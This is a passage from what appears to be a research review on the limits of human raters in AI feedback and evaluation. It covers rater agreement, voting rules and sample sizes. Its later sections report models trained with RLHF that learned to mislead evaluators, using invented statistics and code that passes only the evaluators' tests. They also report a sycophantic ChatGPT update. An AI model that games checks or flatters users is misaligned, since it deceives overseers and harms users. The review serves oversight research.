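The most direct evidence on whether raters notice failures comes from research on emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Some answers comfort the person, some offer another way of seeing the situation, and some endorse the person's account, for example by agreeing that a friend behaved badly. An endorsement can sound kind while reinforcing a mistaken or harmful interpretation.

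Two raters recruited from a university counseling program independently marked these behaviors in 60 answers. Ninety-four adults without this training also marked them, with about three judging each answer. The researchers then took the cases where the two trained raters agreed on whether a behavior was present and compared their judgments with the majority verdict of the lay raters. The agreement columns use two closely related measures, on which 1 means perfect agreement.

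| Behavior | Agreement, trained raters | Agreement, lay raters | Lay majority marks it when present | Lay majority marks it when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 14% |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share it noticed runs from 42% to 75%. Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters have particular difficulty with endorsement, but the lay majority may have recognized all three behaviors equally well and simply been more reluctant to mark an endorsement. Lay raters marked soothing far more readily than endorsing, whether or not the behavior was present. Subtracting the false alarms in the last column from the figures in the column before it leaves 45 to 47 points for all three behaviors.

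Unlike preference raters, these raters had descriptions of the behaviors and were asked about each one. A single rater who is only choosing the better answer would probably notice fewer than 60% of the endorsements. The same people also rated the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings were almost the same whether GPT-5.6 had been told to write as a friend (2.87 on average) or as a therapist (2.78). Yet in the full set of about 9,000 answers, the "friend" agreed with the user's interpretation of events more often, by 13 percentage points.

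This doesn't show that experts would have preferred the therapist's answers, because the trained raters marked behaviors but did not rate helpfulness. Endorsement is also not always a defect, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear it. The comparison relies on the trained raters' own labels, and they agreed only moderately on endorsement. Limiting it to cases on which they agreed leaves out any endorsement that one or both of them missed, so the study doesn't show how many endorsements a trained rater notices.

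A task with known correct answers avoids this circularity. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests whether people can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who listed English language as an area of expertise were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time, although English was not their first language. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers may have misunderstood what counted as expertise. The students may also have been more attentive, so training may not explain the whole gap of about 12 points. Crowdworkers who reported expertise were no more accurate than the others, which is the more useful result for a developer who hires experts through a crowd platform.

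In *EduPanel* (2026), experts scored how much they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They gave planted errors lower scores than correct ratings 77% of the time, but the study had no lay group for comparison.

Physicians can also leave out much of what other physicians consider important. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had physicians write answers to 285 cases. Other physicians graded each answer against 30 criteria written in advance by medical experts, and the average answer met 10.2 of them. The cases were difficult, because the researchers had removed those on which language models met more than half the criteria. Most of the physicians who wrote and graded answers were residents. A physician who would not think to mention a drug interaction may also fail to notice that a model's answer omits it, although writing an answer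 is a different task from judging one.

### The question matters as well as the rater

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests language models on professional tasks that involve visual material such as blueprints and X-rays. Three experts checked work from 50 of the tasks against pass/fail criteria, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. *MKA* uses the same agreement formula as GDPval, but without the complication of ties.

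| Benchmark | What the expert decides | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% | 0.42 at most |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| MKA | Whether the work contains a specified value or feature | 99.8% | 0.996 |

Pass/fail questions alone don't produce high agreement. HealthBench uses them too, and its kappa may be no better than GDPval's. The difference is that many HealthBench criteria call for a medical judgment, while an MKA criterion states the expected value and how far the work may deviate from it. Singh and colleagues expected near-unanimity for this reason. They also limited the comparison to important criteria, focusing on factual, quantitative and structural ones, so agreement might be lower on the rest.

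Most of the expertise in MKA went into the criteria. For each task, a professional spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing an average of 71 criteria. The experts who graded the work did not have to work out what could go wrong. A language model without access to the input files matched 96.2% of their verdicts, so applying the criteria seems to require little professional knowledge. Crowd raters might do nearly as well, though Singh and colleagues did not test this. The 99.8% figure also does not cover defects that the criteria leave out. If nobody wrote a criterion about invented sources, a report that cites one could still pass every check.

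The three benchmarks use different raters and different tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of the question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) come closer in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, in which three communication experts rated replies that people had written to someone sharing a personal problem. On one set of replies, the experts' agreement (median weighted kappa) was 0.76 on whether the reply tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. The experts, the replies and the three-point scale were the same, so the gap must come from the question. A rater can often find an attempt to explore by looking for a question mark, but has to infer whether a reply shows understanding.

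In Chi and colleagues' study, replacing lay raters with trained ones raised agreement by 0.32 to 0.53, depending on the behavior. Asking about soothing instead of endorsing raised it by 0.19 among lay raters and by 0.40 among trained ones. Both effects are large, but the comparison is rough because the trained and lay raters differed in several ways. The trained raters had the original instructions and coded 60 answers each, while lay raters had a simplified version and saw only three. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from practice, which a developer could also give to crowd raters.

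Asking raters a more specific question, such as why a model failed, can add disagreement even when they all recognize the failure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of model reasoning in 11 languages, reports that raters agreed on whether a final answer was correct but not on why the model had failed. They disagreed even though they had a definition and an example of the pattern they were looking for, in which a model notices a key detail and then drops or misuses it. Raters can check a final answer against the correct number, but they have to interpret the reasoning.

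### Error or professional judgment?

Some expert disagreement looks like error that better information could reduce. For part of HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had marked which prompts had missing context or ambiguous wording and which involved uncertain medical evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a disagreement rate of 15%, for example, to 31%. Uncertain medical evidence had no measurable effect, which suggests that competing medical opinions are not the main reason physicians disagree.

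The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most disagreements unresolved. Physicians may also agree that an answer should acknowledge medical uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. Among HealthBench's groups of criteria, those about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate, at 19%.

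The psychiatrists provide the best evidence that experts can disagree for defensible reasons. Jafari and colleagues interviewed all three after they had rated the answers. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user and tended to accept answers that avoided it. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would drive people away. The third emphasized cultural context and gave high marks for stating the model's limits only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on that aspect, while the first used scores from 3 to 5. Neither standard is a mistake, and collecting more labels from the same two psychiatrists would not make their scores agree.

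Jafari and colleagues go further and argue that the third psychiatrist's ratings reflect a coherent view that the answers were both less adequate and more harmful. This depends on whether a higher harm score means more harm. In the paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its results, higher harm scores are worse. The third psychiatrist's averages were 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood. If 5 means most harmful, this psychiatrist considered almost every answer extremely dangerous. It seems more likely that 5 meant safest, in which case the strictest rater on other aspects was the most lenient on harm.

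Even defensible disagreements between raters can be temporary. The dispute over reminders seems to come from a gap in the rating instructions, which left each psychiatrist to decide whether an answer had to include a reminder that it came from an AI. A developer could choose a rule, and the psychiatrists could probably apply it consistently even if one of them disliked it. That would raise agreement without settling which rule is better for users. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them, but this agreement also doesn't settle which standard is better. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or one researcher may have adopted another's standard.

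Experts may not be able to state their standards fully, which would make such rules hard to write. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's own description of the scoring criteria made the model's predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgment is partly tacit. But they used a small model and an editing technique designed mainly for changing facts, and the experts described their criteria only after scoring. The descriptions may have been inaccurate, or the method may have been unable to use them.

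HealthBench differs from the psychiatrist results on how much experts' personal standards matter. Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others overall. Physicians could still apply consistent personal standards in certain cases, such as when deciding whether to send someone to an emergency room, but the analysis would count these as unexplained variation. Showing physicians the same cases twice would help separate such standards from random error, but an omission that a physician missed both times would still look like a consistent standard.

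## How much does combining several raters' judgments help?

A developer who cannot find better raters can have more raters judge each pair and combine their answers, usually by majority vote. Voting is good at removing random errors but works badly for defects that fewer than half of raters notice, because the majority outvotes those who notice them.

### The case for majority voting

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who applied it to juries in 1785. Suppose each of three raters independently picks the better answer with probability q. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

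q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

If each rater is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority of three raters is right with probability q + q(1 − q)(2q − 1). The majority is therefore more accurate than one rater if q is above one half and less accurate if q is below it. The gain is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when each rater is right 79% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if q is above one half and zero if q is below it.

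When Stiennon and colleagues tested this on their summaries, a single labeler agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the most common label among three labelers agreed with them on 77%. If the researchers were always right, q would be 0.72 and the formula would predict 81%. But the researchers made errors too, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose instead that labelers and researchers are all right 83% of the time, which reproduces the 72% agreement. Because researchers are sometimes wrong, even a panel that was always right would agree with a researcher only 83% of the time. The majority of three labelers would be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher about 78% of the time.

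The remaining gap of one point is too small to interpret, because the margins of error on similar agreement rates in the project were two to four points. A larger gap could have meant that labelers shared some errors, or just that some pairs were harder than others. For example, raters who are always right on half the pairs and guess on the rest are right 75% of the time, alone or in a panel. A small gap also doesn't show that shared errors were rare, because if labelers and researchers both missed an invented detail in a summary, their matching labels counted as agreement.

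### Raters who err together

Condorcet's argument requires independent errors. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, five raters count as 2.3 and ten as 2.7, and no panel can exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

The formula describes only how much the average varies. If the errors lean in one direction, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Changing the question can then help more than adding raters. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) simulated raters who differed in how readily they applied a label. Asking them which of two items deserved the label more gave better results than a majority vote on each item, and extra votes narrowed the difference only slightly. A strict rater is equally strict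 with both items, so her strictness cancels out in a comparison. Preference labels already have this advantage, but comparing does not correct the error when a rater misses a defect in one of the answers.

### When only a minority notices

Suppose a developer asks five raters to flag answers that contain an invented source. When an answer has one, 30% of raters notice it, and each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. The table shows what happens when the developer requires one, two or three flags before counting an answer as defective. The last column assumes that 2% of all answers have the defect.

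| Rule | Defective answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Flagged answers that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 41% | 4% |
| At least two of five | 47% | 8% | 11% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 0.9% | 28% |

A majority vote of five raters catches about half as many invented sources as a single rater, and a majority vote of 25 would catch only 2%. Flagging an answer if any of the five raters objects catches 83%, because all five miss the defect with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. This rule also flags 41% of sound answers, because all five raters pass a sound answer with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

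The any-rater rule is therefore useful mainly as a first step before fact-checking. In this example, a checker would have to read about 25 flagged answers to find each invented source, compared with 50 answers picked at random, so using five raters per answer only halves the checking. If raters wrongly flagged only 1% of sound answers, about one flagged answer in four would contain an invented source. Asking raters to name the source they doubt could reduce false flags and would make each flag quicker to check.

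These figures assume that raters notice defects independently. In practice, some invented sources are probably easy to spot and others nearly impossible. In the next table, the noticing rate varies between defects but still averages 30%. The middle row uses a beta distribution for the rate, a common choice for probabilities that vary.

| Correlation in noticing | Caught by any one of five | Caught by a majority of five |
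|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, all raters spot the same 30% of invented sources and miss the rest, so adding raters doesn't catch any more. Agreement rates don't show which row applies, because raters also agree when they are right. To find out, a developer would have to plant known defects and have several raters read each one.

With preference labels, raters who miss the defect still vote, and some of them prefer the sound answer for other reasons. Let u be the share of these raters who do. A rater then chooses the sound answer with probability

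q = s(1 − η) + (1 − s)u

and voting helps only if q is above one half. With an error rate of 0.16 and a noticing rate of 30%, this requires u to be above 35%. With a noticing rate of 10%, it has to be above 46%. If u is 28%, q is 0.45, so a majority of five chooses the sound answer 41% of the time and a majority of 101 only 16% of the time.

Some models of crowd labeling assume that most raters are right about every item, so they don't cover items that most raters get wrong. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), which studies how to choose the next item to label, makes this assumption.

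### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can also give more weight to better raters. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates raters' error rates when the right answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

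If a rater's errors are equally likely in either direction, her vote gets a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is her accuracy. A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. One 95% rater can therefore outvote four 60% raters, whose weights add up to 1.6.

Weighting raters by their estimated reliability works less well when the accurate rater is the only one who notices a defect. Suppose one of five raters recognizes invented sources and the other four prefer the answers that contain them. If all the pairs involve invented sources, her labels contradict the provisional ones, so her estimated reliability falls. If such pairs make up only 2% of the data, she agrees with the others on the remaining 98% as often as they agree among themselves. She therefore gets about the same weight as they do, and the other four outvote her on the pairs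 with invented sources.

Items with known answers avoid this problem. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) recommends spending part of the labeling budget on them when there are no earlier data on labelers' accuracy. Some of these items must contain invented sources if they are to identify raters who notice them. Twenty such items per rater would estimate the rate at which each rater notices invented sources with a standard error of about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a rater who notices most of them from one who notices few.

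The same paper describes collecting labels on an item until the combined label passes a confidence threshold, which saves money on easy items. But the confidence can be misleading if raters make the same mistakes. If each rater is independently right 84% of the time, two matching labels give more than 96% confidence, so a threshold of 95% would stop collection after two raters. When 30% of raters notice an invented source, the first two both miss it 49% of the time, and if they also prefer the same answer, collection stops before anyone else sees the pair.

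Differences in taste make reliability harder to estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who sometimes judges carefully and sometimes picks at random. Even when judging carefully, an annotator may have different preferences from an expert. On pairs that split the population 70–30, two careful people agree only 58% of the time, so a developer would need about 400 pairs to tell a careful annotator from one who picks at random by comparing their choices with an expert's. Liu and colleagues propose checking instead whether annotators make the same choice when shown a pair again. If careful annotators do so 90% of the time, about a dozen repeated pairs would be enough, but repeats still don't catch someone who misses the same defect twice.

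### Dropping dissent or keeping it

HelpSteer3 kept the three labels that agreed most. If 30% of raters would notice a defect, there is a 67% chance that only one or two out of five will notice it. In those cases, keeping the three labels that agree most removes every correct judgment.

The evidence is mixed on whether to combine labels before training. In simulations for *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), networks trained on one majority label per item did better than networks trained on all the raw labels for the same items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites work by Cheng and colleagues that found the opposite when the statistical model fit the data well, but found majority voting more robust when it did not. Voting reduces label errors only if the majority is usually right.

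Keeping every vote at least preserves the size of the disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates how two items can have the same winning label even though one had a much narrower majority. In the blue-sky example, a majority vote would record that the answer with the invented glacier experiment won, but not that the split was seven to three.

A reward model can learn to favor worse answers even when it is trained on each rater's separate vote. If 55% of raters prefer answers with invented sources, training on the separate votes gives those answers a reward of +0.20, and training on majorities of five gives them +0.38. Using majorities of five also roughly doubles most other differences in score, so it has much the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

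A developer could instead use split votes to find pairs worth checking, but ordinary errors also split votes. If five raters are each independently right 84% of the time, at least one dissents on 58% of pairs. Dissent is more useful when raters also record their reasons.

Combining votes can also discard good answers. In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues compared choosing one winner per prompt with keeping every answer that at least two of three participants accepted.

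| Answer | Prompts won under the single-winner rule | Prompts where a majority accepted it | Acceptances on prompts it did not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 30% |
| B | 36 | 80 | 55% |
| C | 14 | 73 | 80% |

The three answers had similar support, but the single-winner rule makes A look dominant and C marginal. In one case, the rule kept practical advice about speaking Malay in a private company and discarded an answer about the tension between national identity and business norms, even though two of the three participants had also accepted that answer.

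A's lead may come largely from how the researchers handled ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, and the researchers describe the choice between tied answers as arbitrary. Participants accepted B more often than A overall, 220 times to 212, so A's much larger number of wins would make sense if most ties went to the first letter. A stricter test based on unanimous acceptance also has a problem. Participants unanimously accepted more than one answer on 23 prompts, but random acceptance at the same overall rate would produce about 20 such prompts.

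Any rule that keeps only one answer does discard the others. Keeping every answer with majority support would avoid this loss, but it would not remove defects that most people miss. It would probably keep the answer with the invented glacier experiment.

### Does discussion find errors or produce conformity?

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, either because discussion corrected their errors or because some researchers gave in to others.

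Suppose two researchers each judge 84% of pairs correctly. They are both right on about 70% of pairs, both wrong on about 3%, and disagree on the other 27%. If they discuss every disagreement until they agree, their joint accuracy rises to 97% when the discussion always leads them to the right answer, but stays at 84% when one of them gives in at random.

The difference matters even more for defects that few people notice. In a panel of five with a noticing rate of 30%, at least one rater notices an invented source 83% of the time. If anyone who notices can show the others that the source does not exist, the panel catches as many invented sources as the any-rater rule does, and it can also withdraw false flags. If the panel follows the majority, it catches only 16%. Discussion seems more likely to help with claims that raters can look up than with matters of taste, where a rater has no comparable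 way to prove her point.

The 95% figure doesn't show which of these happened, because Stiennon and colleagues don't report who changed their minds or whether the changes were right. They may also have discussed pairs that were easier to resolve. A better test would have raters label pairs with known defects before and after discussion, then count how many correct and incorrect labels changed.

Recording independent labels first also protects against raters picking up each other's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers a shared chat room where they could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons. This may have cleared up misunderstandings, but it also gave mistakes a way to spread, which would make a later vote among the labelers less informative than a vote among people who had never talked. The labelers did write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original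 post, so the post could not influence their reading. This brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

### More labels per pair or more pairs?

A developer who collects an extra label on one pair could have labeled another pair instead. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, even though they had found that voting improved agreement.

When comparing two models, the formula for correlated raters favors collecting one label on each of many pairs over several labels on fewer pairs. In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the labels themselves, which is high when raters respond to the same qualities in the answers. If the two models are about equally good, ρ equals kappa, which is 0.46 when raters agree 73% of the time. Five labels on one pair are then worth only 1.8 labels on separate pairs, and even an unlimited number are worth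 only 2.2. In the example of a defect in 2% of answers, a developer who averaged three labels per pair would need about 1.2 million labels, compared with 632,000 with one label per pair.

Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. To find the better of two binary classifiers with a large enough labeling budget, collecting one label per item is best. Reward models choose between two answers, so the result also applies to testing them. With raters who are right 84% of the time, taking a majority of three increases the measured difference in accuracy by 27%. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The increase from a majority of three never exceeds 50%, so labeling more items is always better in this comparison. A numerical search over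 nearly five billion settings suggests that the result also holds for small budgets.

The proof assumes that raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item. The result can also fail if label errors favor the worse classifier, or if new items are expensive. If a new pair costs as much as c labels, the formula for correlated raters gives the best number of labels per pair as

√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

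With ρ = 0.46, the best number of labels per pair is about one if a pair costs as much as a label, and three or four if it costs ten times as much. Most chat prompts are cheap, but a GDPval task that takes a professional seven hours to complete may justify several graders.

Some simulations seem to contradict this advice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments. They compared a model that reproduced the human ratings with one that slightly distorted them. When they measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating, even five to ten ratings per item were too few for a reliable comparison, and with 1,000 items they needed at least 25. For a fixed total number of ratings, using as many as 100 per item could make the comparison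 more sensitive. But when they instead counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Measures that use the full distribution of ratings benefited most from extra raters.

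The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what the evaluation should measure. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label, whereas the simulations treat the distribution of human opinion as the correct answer. A single rating gives little information about a distribution. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and one from 100 raters about five. The simulations also assume that ratings of different items are independent, although in practice the same person often rates many items.

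The benefit of repeated labels is less clear for training than for testing. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 labeled three times, and Dorner and Hardt report that single labels did better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. They also cite an older study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels worked better for certain decision trees when the labels were very noisy. The best choice of labels can also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained a language model on weak labels costing 10 cents each and good ones costing a dollar. Weak labels alone were best up to $64, good labels alone were best above $1,024, and a mix was best in between. But the weak labels came from a small language model, so the thresholds may be different for human raters.

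For subtle failures, the choice between rating more answers and using more raters per answer depends on whether the developer wants to know that a defect exists or to find the answers that have it. In the earlier example without false alarms, one rater reading each of 500 answers had a 95% chance of finding at least one invented source. With the same number of readings, five raters reading each of 100 answers have an 81% chance. However, using five raters finds a larger share of the invented sources in the answers covered, which matters more when the developer has to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

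## Which failures stay hidden however many labels are collected?

With unlimited labels, a developer would know exactly how often raters prefer one answer to another, but not why. A failure can stay hidden because almost no rater notices it, because a minority notices it and their votes look like ordinary disagreement, or because raters like something else about the answer enough to choose it anyway.

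### What the labels look like

In the blue-sky example, the same split could come from raters who noticed the invented glacier experiment or from raters who preferred a shorter answer. If no rater notices the invention, asking for written reasons won't reveal it either, because raters will mention only qualities such as length.

When a minority of raters notice an invented claim, knowing who gave each label may provide a clue. The raters who dissent on this pair may also dissent together on other pairs that contain invented claims, which independent random mistakes would not cause. Shared tastes would also cause raters to dissent together, for example if the same people always prefer short answers, so a developer who finds a group that votes together has to read the answers to learn what the group objects to. If noticing depends on luck, such as which sentence a rater happens to check, there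 may be no group to find.

When an answer's appeal outweighs its failure, the labels look better than usual. If 90% of raters, including some who doubted the experiment, choose the long answer because they enjoy reading it, the developer sees a clear winner and high agreement.

The same can happen when comparing whole models. Suppose a new version has a friendlier tone, which alone would make raters choose it in 52% of comparisons, but it also invents sources. Raters notice 30% of the invented sources and then choose the other version 84% of the time, as in the earlier example. The new version could invent a source in almost 19% of its answers before raters were evenly split. If raters noticed only 10% of the invented sources, that figure would rise to 56%. Below these levels, more labels would only make the developer more confident in the new version.

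### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters can also become less likely to notice failures as a model is trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, drawn from the QuALITY reading test, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the second, drawn from the APPS programming benchmark, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

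The researchers hired people to judge the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need around 15 minutes to read one of average length. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

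| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Score from a model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading | Score from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

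Training barely improved the models' correctness but raised evaluators' approval of their outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the reading task, an evaluator who guessed would approve half of the wrong answers. The actual evaluators approved slightly fewer than half before training and many more than half afterwards, so adding evaluators after training would have led to more wrong answers being approved. If all the wrong answers in the first row were equally convincing, a majority of five independent evaluators would have approved about 33% of them before training and 77% after it.

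Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on those outputs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so a lack of effort cannot explain it either.

The trained models had become better at satisfying people's checks. One argument quoted invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the researchers chose the two-test reward because evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They also tended to be harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the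 same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

The main published criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that, in the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage and the language model was given only its beginning. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used as a check, judged that about 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Under those conditions, a model can gain little reward by working out the right answer, but can still gain reward by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third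 of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading setup that used Chatbot Arena votes, but supplied the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment doesn't support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have mattered too.

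Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long texts either. This is a reasonable defense of limiting what the reward model saw, although the paper did not mention that choice. It is a weaker defense of hiding most of the passage from the language model, since a developer would normally want that model to answer correctly.

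The criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but it doesn't affect the measurements of human judgment, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. People who had the passage in front of them still approved around two-thirds of the wrong answers, regardless of how the model had learned to write them. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how strongly standard training produces misleading behavior.

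### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

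OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch a new version of its model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

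Random rater error explains little of this. Random error makes two versions look more alike, but the A/B test favored the update. A larger test would probably have favored it too, with more certainty. Chance may have played some part. Outsiders can't judge how clear the result was because OpenAI didn't publish the numbers.

The episode is mainly a case of appeal outweighing a failure, but here the two were largely the same, because users liked answers that agreed with them and the failure was excessive agreement. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time, so even a perfectly consistent rater could reward advice that later turns out to be bad.

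It also mattered that only a minority noticed the problem. The expert testers sensed something that the A/B test missed, but their few, vague impressions were easy to overrule. If one of them had written that the model praised bad plans, OpenAI could have checked that claim directly.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the update was an improvement. If users' ratings favor flattery, they favor it in both training and testing.

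Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

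### Measuring noticing rates with planted errors

A researcher can measure how often raters notice a defect by planting it in some of a set of answers that passed a thorough check. Raters then review the whole set without knowing which answers were changed. The share of planted errors that they report is the noticing rate, s. The share of unchanged answers in which they report an error is the false-alarm rate.

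With n independent judgments, the 95% interval for the noticing rate extends about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

in each direction. If s is 30%, an interval of five percentage points either way takes about 320 judgments. Ideally, each would concern a different error. If ten raters each judge the same 32 errors, and some errors are easier to notice than others, with a correlation of 0.3 between raters, the interval widens to about ten points either way.

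*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an OpenAI study of this kind on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors checked that a language-model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors then reviewed the programs and wrote down any problems they found. These reviewers came from the group that labeled ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' Python experience, and could run the code and consult manuals. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

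Even so, the contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They also thought that some contractors did not know the relevant programming libraries, and that some bugs were hard to find. The models raised more false alarms than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did by itself.

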